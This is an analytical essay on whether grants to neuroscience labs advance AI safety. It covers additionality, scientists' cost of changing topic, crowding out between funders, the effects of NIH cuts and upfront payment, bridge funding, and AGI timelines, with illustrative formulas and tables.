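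Other people's spending can raise or lower the value of a donation, depending on how returns grow with spending. Suppose a mouse map costs $100 million and is useless until finished. If public funders have paid $90 million, a safety donor's $10 million completes the map. If they have paid nothing, the same $10 million achieves nothing unless others pay the rest. Under logarithmic returns, the $90 million of public money would make the donor's last dollar worth a tenth as much as it would be with no public funding.

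## Whether a small grant changes what neuroscientists do

A neuroscience lab that receives money from an AI safety funder usually already has projects, and other funders pay for most of them. If the lab would have run the same experiments without the grant, the donor has mainly freed up money for whatever the lab wanted to do next. How much that matters depends on what neuroscientists work on without AI safety funding.

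### The field's own priorities

The NIH BRAIN Initiative has said it will emphasise continuing three large projects: an atlas of the brain's cell types, maps of the brain's wiring, and a set of tools for reaching particular types of cell. It is also building a programme to measure behaviour alongside brain activity, and it wants to train early-career researchers. Because NIH weighs its priorities as well as scientific merit, a lab that wants BRAIN money has a reason to propose work that fits those priorities.

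Some of this would help with AI safety, because several proposals in Amaranth's roadmap need wiring maps or behavioural data. But BRAIN's supporters defend the programme on medical grounds. The Transmitter reported that the American Brain Coalition, besides its letter to Congress, planned a congressional briefing on the clinical advances, discoveries and technologies BRAIN had produced.

NeuroAI researchers work closer to AI, but most of their goals aren't about safety either. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) sets out a roadmap based on a workshop that NSF convened in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. The roadmap is organised around what current AI does badly. Although AI can pass the bar exam, it can't clear a dinner table. Most systems stop learning once their training ends, and they need enormous amounts of energy and data. The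 long-term goals include robots that cope with ordinary human surroundings and an AI supercomputer that uses less power than a household appliance.

The single paragraph on "Ethics and safety" covers the liability problems of robots and brain implants, the risk that systems which model emotions could manipulate people, and the difficulty of certifying a system that keeps learning. It doesn't mention AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. A few of the technical goals would still be useful for safety, such as AI that represents its own uncertainty and robots with low-level controllers that engineers can prove safe.

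Anthony Zador, the NSF workshop paper's first author, also wrote the proposal in Amaranth's roadmap to train AI in the order that evolution followed. The workshop paper includes a closely related idea, to start neural networks from structures produced by simulated evolution or development instead of from random settings. The roadmap's reason for copying evolution is to avoid dangerous errors, and the workshop paper's is to need less data and make continual learning easier. Both reasons may be right, and it isn't dishonest to give each audience the one it cares about. But a donor can't tell from the safety paragraph of a proposal whether the work needs safety funding.

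### How much of a grant is additional

Additionality is the share of a grant that pays for work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a donor gives a grant G, and a share d of it pays for work that would have happened anyway. The additionality is then 1 − d. The lab, or whoever was going to fund it, now has dG to spend on something else. If each freed dollar does r times as much for safety as a dollar of the additional work, the effective amount of the grant is

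G(1 − d + dr)

For example, suppose a $1 million grant has d = 0.6 and r = 0.05 (both invented). The lab spends $400,000 on new safety work and $600,000 on experiments it had already budgeted for, so it moves $600,000 of its own money to a study of epilepsy. With r = 0.05, the epilepsy study is worth $30,000 to the donor. The effective amount is $430,000, so each effective dollar costs the donor $2.33.

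The table gives the effective amount of the same $1 million grant for other values.

| Share that would have happened anyway (d) | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $800,000 | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| 0.6 | $400,000 | $430,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $145,000 | $550,000 |

The donor can nearly ignore r when d is low, but a high d makes most of the grant's value depend on what the lab does with the freed money. If the lab spends it the way the average neuroscientist would, r equals a, the fraction of neuroscience spending that serves AI safety anyway. A donor who picks a lab with relevant interests can reasonably hope for a higher r. But r can also be negative, if the freed money makes AI more powerful without making it safer. With r at −0.5 and d at 0.6, the $1 million grant is worth only $100,000.

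The formula doesn't account well for timing. If the lab would have run the experiment three years later without the grant, the grant's effect is to make it happen three years earlier. That could be worth a lot to a donor who expects human-level AI soon, and very little to one who doesn't.

No one seems to have measured d or r for safety-motivated neuroscience. Economists have studied similar questions in medical research, mostly with NIH data.

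### The price of changing a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. Most scientists who apply to NIH propose their own projects, but NIH also sets money aside for particular topics and publishes requests for applications. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. An AI safety funder is trying to do roughly the same thing in neuroscience.

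Myers used software to score how closely each scientist's past papers matched each request, and then looked at who applied. Across about 20 million scientist-request pairs, the average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800. More money attracted more applicants, but similarity to past work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1 percent for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

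Myers estimated that a scientist would want about four times the expected funding to take on a project one standard deviation further from their past work. One standard deviation is a short distance. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species.

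The Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which put the price of moving one scientist by one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. At that price, the entire $1 million to $4 million a year that safety-motivated neuroscience receives under the narrow definition would move one to four scientists that far. A typical Foresight grant would be too small to do this for even one scientist.

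But NIH doesn't pay anywhere near four times as much for the topics it picks. In their first year, its targeted awards were about 9 percent larger than other awards in the same research area, or 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. NIH can pay so little extra because it mostly finds scientists who already work on something similar, rather than persuading others to switch. Myers also concluded that these scientists' higher productivity may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research.

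A safety funder could use the same approach. A lab that already records from the visual cortex of mice would need new images and some new analysis to find out how neurons respond to adversarial examples. A lab that studies aggression in mice could test for spite using animals it already keeps. By Myers's measure, these would probably be small changes of topic, whereas either project would be a large change for a lab that works on Parkinson's disease.

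The estimates should carry over fairly well to established neuroscientists, who compete for the same NIH money and need similarly expensive equipment. They apply less well to students who haven't chosen a topic, or to AI researchers who want to learn some neuroscience. The data are also old, mostly from the early and middle 2000s. And because NIH often picks topics that scientists have avoided, part of the price may reflect dislike of the topic rather than its distance from their work, so neuroscientists who are curious about AI might ask for less money.

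In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at the 150 US universities and colleges with the most research funding how they would use a grant that wasn't tied to a topic. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length, and the professor chose from five ways it might change their work, such as taking on riskier projects or doing the same work faster. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their current projects, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would start something less related to their current work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure.

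In Myers and Tham's survey of professors, changing the size or length of a grant by 15 to 30 percent, about as much as real grants might plausibly change, altered the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The professors were told they could use the money for any research, so the survey doesn't show what happens when a donor specifies the experiment. It suggests that labs given unrestricted money will mostly do more of what they were already doing.

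### What the freed money might do for safety

Money that a grant frees up may still benefit safety, because research often has uses its funder didn't intend. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens in medicine.

NIH's institutes generally fund applications in order of their scores until the money runs out. Which applications succeed near the cutoff is largely luck, so some research areas get a few more grants than expected and others get fewer. Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of NIH grants made between 1980 and 2005 on patents by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents.

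Many of the patents were for diseases other than the one the funding institute was meant to tackle. In separate estimates, the same $10 million produced 1.4 patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for other diseases. These figures are imprecise and add up to more than 2.7, so the ratio between them is rough. But Azoulay and colleagues conclude that at least half of the benefit fell outside the intended disease.

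If money for cancer research helps people with other diseases this often, a dollar freed up for epilepsy research might also do something for AI safety, but the connection is much less direct. Diseases share genes and cells, so a study of cell division in frog embryos could be relevant to both cancer and tissue regeneration, and a large drug industry is looking for results it can sell. For a paper on the mouse hypothalamus to make AI safer, somebody who works on AI has to notice it, understand it, and turn it into something an engineer can build. Zador and colleagues say that important findings in neuroscience go unused for years because nobody in a position to apply them understands why they matter. The patent results are a good reason to think r is above zero, but they don't help us choose between 0.05 and 0.005.

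### When funders displace each other

A grant can also displace money from other funders. If a donor helps pay for a wiring map and another funder withdraws in response, part of the donation only replaces the other funder's money.

Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, writing for the economics site VoxEU, found that US government spending displaces other funders' spending on infectious and parasitic disease research. They had data on 15 diseases and 41 countries and organisations from 2007 to 2014. A serious outbreak makes every funder spend more at once, which would hide any displacement, so they used changes in the membership of congressional committees, which affect US spending but shouldn't affect what other governments decide. When the US government spent 10 percent more on a disease, other governments and charities spent 2 to 3 percent less on it the following year. An extra US dollar therefore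 raised total spending by 70 to 80 cents, which corresponds to a d of 0.2 to 0.3.

Some funders deliberately withdraw when the government starts funding the same work. A programme officer at the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private foundation, told the researchers that the foundation avoids areas the government already funds, and that it closed its translational science programmes when NIH developed similar ones.

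Public money sometimes attracts private money. *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023) examined every private donation to a large public university from 1938 to 2012 and found that NSF research grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. A British study described by OHE, a health economics research organisation, found that public spending on medical research probably encourages donations to medical charities.

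A grant's effect also depends on how the recipient responds. According to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, social service and arts organisations put significantly less effort into fundraising when they receive more government money. But a government grant, or a large enough private gift, can show other donors that a charity is good. These effects work in opposite directions, and Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, called the extent of displacement an open question.

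Most of this evidence concerns what happens when a government, usually the largest funder, spends more. An AI safety donor is a small funder by comparison. NIH spends so much on neuroscience that it is unlikely to notice an extra $1 million, let alone cut its own spending in response.

Other safety funders might notice the grant, since there are only a few of them and each presumably looks for gaps the others have left. If Astera announced a programme on adversarial examples in the visual cortex, Foresight would have a good reason to fund something else. This displacement would do little harm, because Foresight would probably spend the money on another safety project. In that case r is close to 1, and the effective amount of Astera's grant is close to the full amount even if d is high.

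### Absorbed by the lab, or steering it

The strongest reason to expect labs to absorb small grants without changing their research is that this takes little effort, while properly changing direction would take far more. Lab heads have more ideas than money. Someone who was already going to record from the visual cortex can add a paragraph about robust AI, apply to a safety funder, and run the experiment as planned. The lab can accurately report that the grant paid for the recordings, but the grant also frees up money elsewhere in the lab's budget, which the donor never sees. Few AI safety funders employ neuroscientists who could spot this.

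The same public money could also let a small grant steer research. Suppose NIH has already paid $2 million for a lab's microscope, animals and staff, and showing the animals a set of adversarial images would cost another $50,000 (invented figures). A donor who pays the $50,000 chooses the question and gets an experiment that would cost many times as much if the lab had to be equipped and staffed from scratch. Some projects need no new experiment, because researchers can reanalyse recordings that other labs have made public.

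The disagreement is about whether the lab would have asked the safety question without the grant. It probably would not have studied adversarial examples, which few neuroscientists have worked on. But labs often would have made wiring maps anyway, since NIH and Wellcome already fund them, and another $1 million for a $20 million project will probably just add to the budget without changing the research. The grant would make a difference if it led the team to map something it would otherwise have left out, such as the circuits behind compassion.

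Supporters of small grants also argue that they lead to bigger ones. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* describes 16 pilot grants from a medical research alliance in Georgia, which cost $812,067 in total. The researchers later won 20 more grants worth $23.4 million, or about $29 for every dollar of pilot money. That ratio overstates the typical return, because the 16 were case examples from 183 pilot projects. If the other 167 cost the same on average and led to nothing, the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1. Some of these researchers would surely also have won later grants without a pilot grant.

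Follow-on funding can also reverse a small grant's effect on what a lab studies. If a safety funder pays for a pilot and NIH pays for the main study, the lab has to make a medical case to NIH and may well drop the part about AI.

A small grant is likely to change what a lab does when it pays for a specific experiment that other funders have ignored and the lab already has the equipment and skills to do it. Most other small grants to established labs are likely to pay for work the labs would have done anyway.

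### Which grants pay for the most new work

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has compared these designs for AI safety.

| Design | Likely additionality | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| General support for an established lab | Low | The lab does more of the same |
| Contribution to a large public project | Low, unless it changes the plan | Other funders would have covered the cost |
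| Open call on a safety topic | Medium | Applicants relabel work they had planned |
| Funding for an application NIH narrowly rejected | Medium | The applicant would have succeeded on the next try |
| Seed grant for a new project | Medium to high | A later funder changes the aim |
| One extra experiment in a lab with the right equipment | High | The lab had already planned it |
| Fellowship for someone changing fields | High | The fellow drifts into ordinary neuroscience |
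| New organisation | High | It hires people away from similar work |

The difference between the best and worst designs could be large. If d is 0.9 for general support and 0.2 for extra experiments, and r is 0.05 for both, $1 million has an effective value of $145,000 as general support and $810,000 as twenty extra experiments at $50,000 each. Finding twenty good experiments would be hard, and checking them would take much more of the funder's time.

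Some evidence favours flexible money. In an earlier study that Myers and Tham describe, Azoulay and co-authors compared leading biomedical scientists who had grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with others who had NIH grants. The Hughes grants were larger and longer, with fewer restrictions. Their holders produced more high-impact papers (and more low-impact ones) and were more likely to change the direction of their research. It is hard to tell which feature of the grants made the difference, and the choice of scientists may partly explain the results. The study could inform a donor who wants new directions in general, but a donor who wants a particular direction can't count on flexible money to produce it.

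Applications that NIH has narrowly rejected would suit a donor with no neuroscientists on staff, because expert reviewers have already read them. These applications are probably about as good as the ones just above the cutoff. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant link, among funded grants near the cutoff, between a grant's rank and the number of publications or patents that followed. But scientists can revise and resubmit a rejected application, so the donor may only be bringing the work forward by a year or so. NIH also keeps rejected applications confidential, so the donor would have to ask scientists to share them. Very few would have anything to do with AI safety.

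Fellowships avoid most of the cost that Myers measured, because they go to people who already want to change direction. Zador and colleagues recommend placing researchers with AI training in neuroscience labs for one to three years. They advise sending several to the same institution, because people on their own in an unfamiliar department rarely thrive. They want to build better AI, but a safety funder could copy the scheme. Astera's fellowship for Steven Byrnes probably has high additionality too, because a neuroscience agency would be very unlikely to pay a physicist to read about the hypothalamus and think about reward functions for AGI.

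New organisations such as E11 Bio might not exist without philanthropy. But funding them adds less than it appears to if their staff would have built similar tools at a university. They also tend to need tens of millions of dollars, far more than a small grant would cover.

Targeted calls can lose their focus, even at NIH. Myers describes how Congress asked for research on the Zika virus after the outbreak of 2016–17, and NIH included work on a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against many pathogens. A safety funder that asks for "brain-inspired approaches to safe AI" risks a similar loss of focus, because applicants can relabel other work to fit. Relabeling is much harder if the funder asks for recordings of how neurons in the visual cortex respond to a given set of adversarial images.

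Naming the experiment in the grant agreement and paying in stages as the lab delivers its data both help for the same reason. But these terms only ensure that the lab does the work, which it might have done without the grant. Offering a longer grant is unlikely to help much, since the average professor in Myers and Tham's survey would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

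To find out whether its grants lead to work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, a funder could contact rejected applicants two years later and see how many did the project anyway. This is a better check than asking applicants what other applications they have pending and what they would do if rejected, because they have an incentive to say they would do nothing. In *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren made a similar comparison on a large scale, using NIH grant applications submitted between 1980 and 2000 to study how winning a grant affected a scientist's later publications.

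A small funder would get a much less precise answer. If six of ten rejected applicants went ahead anyway, the best estimate of d would be 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.88. For a $1 million grant with r at 0.05, the effective amount would then range from about $750,000 down to about $160,000. Safety funders could narrow the range by pooling their records of rejected applicants, which would cost them very little.

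## What public cuts do to the value of private money

The neurology and mental health institutes had almost the same budgets in FY2025 as in FY2024, but they awarded 32 percent fewer new grants. A donor who looks only at budgets would miss this drop and misjudge which laboratories need money.

### Why laboratories feel more or less than the total

NIH normally pays for a grant one year at a time. Jeremy Berg, who used to run NIH's general medical sciences institute, estimates in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that NIH has already promised about three-quarters of its grant money to existing projects when a fiscal year begins. If NIH keeps those promises, a 5 percent cut in grant money reduces the money for new grants by about 20 percent.

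A budget cut can hurt labs that already have grants less than its size suggests. When the BRAIN Initiative lost $278 million in FY2024, it kept paying existing grants and cancelled calls for new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*. Some applicants learned by email that the grants they had applied for no longer existed.

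When an agency pays for several years of a grant upfront, fewer labs get new grants from the same budget. Suppose an agency has $128 million a year, and every grant costs $1 million a year for four years. The agency owes $96 million to grants in their second, third or fourth year, which leaves $32 million to start 32 new ones. A grant paid upfront uses $4 million of that, which could have started four ordinary grants. If half of the new money goes to upfront grants, the agency can start 4 of those and 16 ordinary ones, or 20 in all.

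The table shows the number of new grants if the agency keeps this up and its budget never changes.

| Share of new money paid upfront | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Half | 20 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| All | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

The numbers recover because grants paid upfront need no more money in later years. NIH makes the same point in defence of the policy, saying that it will free a larger part of each year's budget for new projects as the old commitments run out. But if the agency pays for everything upfront, it starts 48 fewer grants over the first three years of the transition, and the number of projects under way drops from 128 to 80, even though it still commits its full $128 million every year. The missing research corresponds to money that the agency has awarded but labs haven't spent yet. Berg says this money stays in the Treasury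 until labs spend it, which they can do early.

Berg told The Transmitter that the upfront payment policy is "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH". Congress limited upfront payment in FY2026 to its FY2025 level. For FY2027, the President has proposed paying for all new and competing research project grants upfront (last row of the table).

### The fall in new grants

NIH made 37 percent fewer new neuroscience awards in FY2025 than its average over the previous nine years (Mesa 2025, *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*). The mental health institute's new grants fell from 820 in FY2024 to 427, and the neurology institute's from 1,013 to 816. New grants in other fields also fell, but apparently by less. New NIH and NSF grants fell by about a quarter against a ten-year average, according to a Nature analysis cited in Times Higher Education's *US science budgets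 have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?*

Mesa attributes the fall largely to upfront payment, which fits the mental health institute better than the neurology institute. According to *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the amount paid upfront for new and competing research project grants rose from $40 million to $125 million at the mental health institute, but only from $155 million to $161 million at the neurology institute.

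AAMC also gives these amounts as shares of all the money for such grants, so it is possible to work out the totals. They fell from about $450 million to $320 million at the mental health institute, and from about $550 million to $460 million at the neurology institute. So both institutes had less to spend on new and competing projects, however they paid for them. Part of the explanation may be that they funded as many continuing grants as before, or more. (AAMC uses a strict definition of upfront payment and may miss some of it.)

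### Cancelled, late and rushed

By 30 May 2025 the Trump administration had cancelled $323 million in neuroscience grants, according to The Transmitter's *NIH cuts quash $323 million for neuroscience research and training*. About a third of that paid for training, brain atlases and other shared resources. Some of the money has come back. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees in all fields, reported in Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026), 35 percent said they had recovered all their funding, 26 percent some of it and 27 percent none.

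Public money has also been arriving late. With three months of FY2026 left, NIH had yet to award about half of its budget for outside research, and more than 400 renewals were over 60 days late, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026).

Even short funding delays do lasting damage. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow people in labs whose main NIH grant was renewed more than 30 days late. In labs with only one such grant, the gap made people 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely to stop working in the United States. About half of those people seem to have left the country for good. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, and professors were unaffected. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, and labs with several grants showed no effect.

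Applicants also have less time, and many funding calls are overdue. On 31 August 2026, BRAIN opened a call that gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for about $1 million a year. "A month is crazy," a former grantee said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reported that 205 of the 336 funding calls NIH still listed as forthcoming had passed their promised date without a full announcement.

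Jennifer Troyer, a former senior official at NIH's genome institute, told The Transmitter in 2026 that agencies and labs had lost so many people that they would struggle to finish the year's work even if budgets recovered. That August, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust called funding uncertainty "a new reality in the US" and asked colleagues how they were coping. The Transmitter's *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* (2026) collects their replies, which ranged from cynicism to defiance.

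### The case that cuts make private money more valuable

A donor can now fund skilled people who used to be expensive or unavailable, because they are looking for work and some will accept less. Tham and colleagues found that people who stayed employed in the United States after a funding gap earned 20 percent less than peers whose funding had continued.

Donors may get more for their money by finishing projects that lost public funding partway through. In 2025 the administration cancelled two BRAIN grants to Harvard-led teams that were building microscopes to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the volume anyone had mapped in such detail. The grants had paid $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Several of the roadmap's proposals need wiring maps, and NIH had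 already paid for the early stages of this one. A scientist named Morrison told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that stopping a grant in the middle may make the work already done worthless. If so, a donor who funds the rest of a project also keeps the earlier work from being wasted.

When public funding is cut, private money gains the most value where it can support particular projects that would otherwise stop. Cuts also make the whole field more neglected, but that effect is small. The earlier worked example assumed $20 million of targeted spending and $20 billion of general neuroscience spending, 1 percent of which served AI safety by accident. If general spending fell by a tenth, the effective size of the field would shrink from $220 million to $200 million, and the marginal dollar would be worth 10 percent more.

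### The case that cuts make it less valuable

Labs that lose public money look for other funding. BioRender, which sells illustration software to scientists, surveyed 311 US scientists and research leaders. Nearly 70 percent of the senior leaders said they were pursuing money from foundations, industry and other non-federal sources, and some were "pivoting directions". A software company's survey is weak evidence, but López Lloreda found a similar pattern in a small sample. Of 33 lab heads, about eight said they were getting less federal money and more from foundations and charities than five years earlier.

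Some of these labs will say they are interested in AI safety, and a few will be sincere. A larger pool of applicants also gives a funder more choice. But a lab head who has to lay someone off next month has a much stronger reason to relabel a project than one who only wants a bigger budget.

The other worry is that backfilling can look very good by the standard of additionality, because the work would have stopped without the donor, even if the project does not help with AI safety.

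To include this, let v be how much a dollar of the rescued work does for safety, compared with a dollar of work designed for safety. With d and r as before, a grant G is worth

G[(1 − d)v + dr]

The figures below are for a $1 million grant, with invented values and r at 0.05.

| Use of the grant | d | v | Effective amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring map, public funding secure | 0.9 | 0.5 | $95,000 |
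| Same map, public grant cancelled | 0.3 | 0.5 | $365,000 |
| Epilepsy study, public funding secure | 0.9 | 0.05 | $50,000 |
| Same study, public grant cancelled | 0.1 | 0.05 | $50,000 |
| New safety experiment in a well-equipped lab | 0.2 | 1 | $810,000 |

On these numbers, cancellation almost quadruples the value of supporting the map but doesn't change the value of supporting the epilepsy study. The new experiment is still a better use of money than either. Cuts can therefore make rescuing a project much more valuable without making it the best thing to fund, and I don't expect that ranking to change unless the rescued data are unusually relevant.

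### Why private funders can't replace the money

BRAIN received $359 million less in FY2025 than in FY2023. Safety-motivated neuroscience gets $24 million to $29 million a year under the middle definition, which would have covered 7 or 8 percent of that gap if its funders had given it all to BRAIN instead. Under the narrow definition, the money would have covered 1 percent at most. The broad total would have covered 30 to 50 percent, but most of it comes from Astera, and much of Astera's money is for building AI.

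Even a complete transfer would be a bad trade for a safety donor, because it would end the few projects chosen for safety reasons and restore part of a programme that NIH chose for medical reasons. It might also make it easier for Congress to leave the gap unfilled, although sums this small probably wouldn't affect the decision.

### Bridge grants in 2025 and 2026

Some private funders have offered bridge grants, which keep a project going until other money arrives. The Dana Foundation, which supports work on neuroscience and society, set aside $300,000 for researchers who had lost federal money, enough for twelve grants of $25,000. Applicants to its *Rapid Response Neuroscience & Society Bridge Funding Program* had to prove their loss, and the foundation planned to choose among eligible applicants by lottery. The money could keep trainees employed or pay to finish collecting data. Research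 done purely in the lab didn't qualify, which would have excluded most of the roadmap's projects. Dana Foundation (2025) said that private philanthropy could not close the gap.

Harvard offered far more, $250 million of its own money, to cover up to 80 percent of lost grants until June 2026. It told researchers to spend most of their other non-federal funding first, so an outside donor's unrestricted gift to a Harvard lab might mainly have reduced what Harvard had to pay.

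The best-documented rescue is of FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genes that researchers have relied on for about three decades. It lost a federal grant of nearly $2 million in May 2025, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. Harvard paid the staff for a few months, then refused to extend the funding and laid off all eight of its FlyBase employees. The Harvard Crimson reported that the project was ineligible for one of Harvard's continuity funds because the lead scientist's main appointment was in the medical school.

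Donors kept FlyBase going. The US teams raised about $150,000, which together with money raised in England could pay the remaining staff for at least a year, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. FlyBase (2025) thanked Wellcome, the Navigation Fund, and Astera's founders Jed McCaleb and Seemay Chou, among others. By March 2026 the government had restored the US teams' funding but not the University of Cambridge's share, and FlyBase (2026) was asking fly labs for annual contributions to support the Cambridge team.

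A small sum of bridge funding kept a shared resource running until most of the public money came back, though that was too late to save the jobs of several long-serving staff. It is hard to count this as AI safety funding. McCaleb cares about safe AI, and fruit flies are a popular animal for brain emulation, but FlyBase gave no sign that anyone had donated to support AI safety.

### Telling a rescue from general relief

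A safety donor could first ask whether they would have wanted to fund the project before the cut. If they already wanted to fund adversarial-example recordings or a particular wiring map, the cancellation is a reason to act sooner. If they became interested in the project only after it lost its grant, they are probably providing relief. Relief may be kind and good for neuroscience, but it should come from a different budget.

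The grant should also fund something an AI researcher could use, with a result the donor can check, such as finishing the imaging of a particular block of tissue and publishing the data. A grant defined only as six months of salaries could preserve any kind of work.

Timing matters more here than for an ordinary grant. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps of little more than a month did damage, but only in labs with a single main grant. A donor who wants to keep a team together should therefore look for such labs and decide within weeks. Data and microscopes can be stored until funding returns, but the technician who knows how to run the microscope may have left by then.

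Donors will find it hardest to predict whether the public money will return. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling Harvard's funding, and the university later recovered most of it. If a donor had taken over the wiring-map grants that summer, the government might have been funding the same work again by winter. The grant agreement can require that, if the federal grant returns, the lab spend the rest of the donor's money on a named safety experiment, such as mapping a circuit behind compassion that the original plan left out.

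## Whether low funding is deserved

Neuroscience research gets about 1 or 2 percent of AI safety giving, and donors may have good reasons for funding other work. An area can be short of money because nobody has noticed it, or because people who understand it think it is a poor use of money. In the second case, a donor who funds it because few others do will make a mistake that others have avoided.

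Low funding is stronger evidence against an area if other funders have studied it. Suppose a donor initially thinks an area has a 50 percent chance of being worth funding, and that other funders judge correctly 80 percent of the time when they study an area. If they studied this one and gave nothing, the chance that it is worth funding falls to 20 percent. If there is only a 10 percent chance that they studied it, the chance that it is worth funding falls only to 48 percent, so the lack of funding is almost no evidence against it.

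A funder who did look could object that the results will come too late to matter, or that they will make AI more dangerous.

### Will the results arrive in time?

Mineault and colleagues call it a "common and justified" criticism that neuroscience has been far too slow to affect AI. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, over five years, electrode recordings would grow about twofold, imaging about ninefold, and AI computing between 64-fold and 1,000-fold. This gap makes it hard to believe that neuroscience will catch up by continuing as it is, although the quantities aren't directly comparable, since a safety project needs a particular measurement and not a particular growth rate.

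In its announcement of the roadmap, which Granted AI reposts, Amaranth offers to "drastically accelerate this path in <7 years". Counting from the first version in November 2024, that means by late 2031. The offer is for faster progress, which is less than a finished safety method. The 2022 argument for differential neurotechnology development included a more cautious estimate that, with a concerted effort, technologies then in development could meaningfully help AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042.

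AI companies are working to much earlier dates. OpenAI has announced that it met its September 2026 goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. An automated researcher need not be AGI, but it could speed up work towards it. Amaranth itself assumes, in a request for ideas, that general AI will arrive within about three years, in which case most seven-year projects would finish too late.

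If AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, a project that takes t years finishes before AGI arrives with probability (1 − h)^t. If the project's results would be worthless after that, the grant's expected value is multiplied by this probability. The values of h below are illustrative.

| Chance of AGI each year | Average wait | Two-year project | Seven-year project | Fifteen-year project |
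|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 70% | 46% |
| 15% | About 7 years | 72% | 32% | 9% |
| 30% | About 3 years | 49% | 8% | 0.5% |

If the average wait is about three years, a $1 million grant for a seven-year project is worth about $80,000. The project would have to be six times as promising as a two-year project to be worth as much. Engineers also need time to use what neuroscientists find. With h at 15 percent, a two-year delay before they use a result cuts the seven-year project's chance from 32 percent to 23 percent.

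Some results could still be useful after the first AGI, if people remain in control and are building more advanced systems, so the table is too pessimistic in that respect. It is also based on the assumption that every project succeeds, which is too optimistic.

Many grants affect when a project finishes, not whether it happens. Cutting a seven-year project to five years raises its chance of finishing before AGI by 8 percentage points if the average wait for AGI is 20 years, by 12 points if it is about 7 years, and by 9 points if it is about 3 years. Speeding up work is therefore most valuable to a donor who expects AGI neither very soon nor very late, because a slower project could still finish in time if AGI comes very late, and even a faster one would probably be too late if it comes very soon.

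#### Shorter projects and faster neuroscience

A funder can accept all this and still pay for brain research by choosing short projects. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), a request for proposals that includes neurotechnology, lists feasibility "within short AGI timelines" among its criteria and prioritizes projects with concrete milestones in one to three years. An adversarial-example experiment in a lab that already records from the visual cortex might meet that standard. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain probably wouldn't, although a map of one part of the brain could.

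The more ambitious reply is that AI will speed up neuroscience too. *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026), written with Amaranth, acknowledges that neuroscience is slow, with students and postdocs sometimes spending a decade on one project. It proposes using AI agents to read the literature, form hypotheses, analyse data and design experiments. One such agent can already build models that predict neural activity as well as the best existing models.

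Mineault expects animal experiments to remain the slowest step because somebody has to run them, whereas AI agents can test ideas in mathematics or programming quickly and cheaply. So Mineault wants funders to pay for "atlases", datasets broad enough to be used for questions their makers never thought of, and for digital twins, models that stand in for a real brain in many experiments. Agents could then do much of their work without waiting for a lab.

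This is a good plan for speeding up neuroscience, but it may not help neuroscience keep pace with AI. AI research consists largely of writing and running code, which is the kind of work that agents speed up most. If agents made AI research five times faster and neuroscience twice as fast, neuroscience would fall further behind AI even though it would finish sooner than it would without agents.

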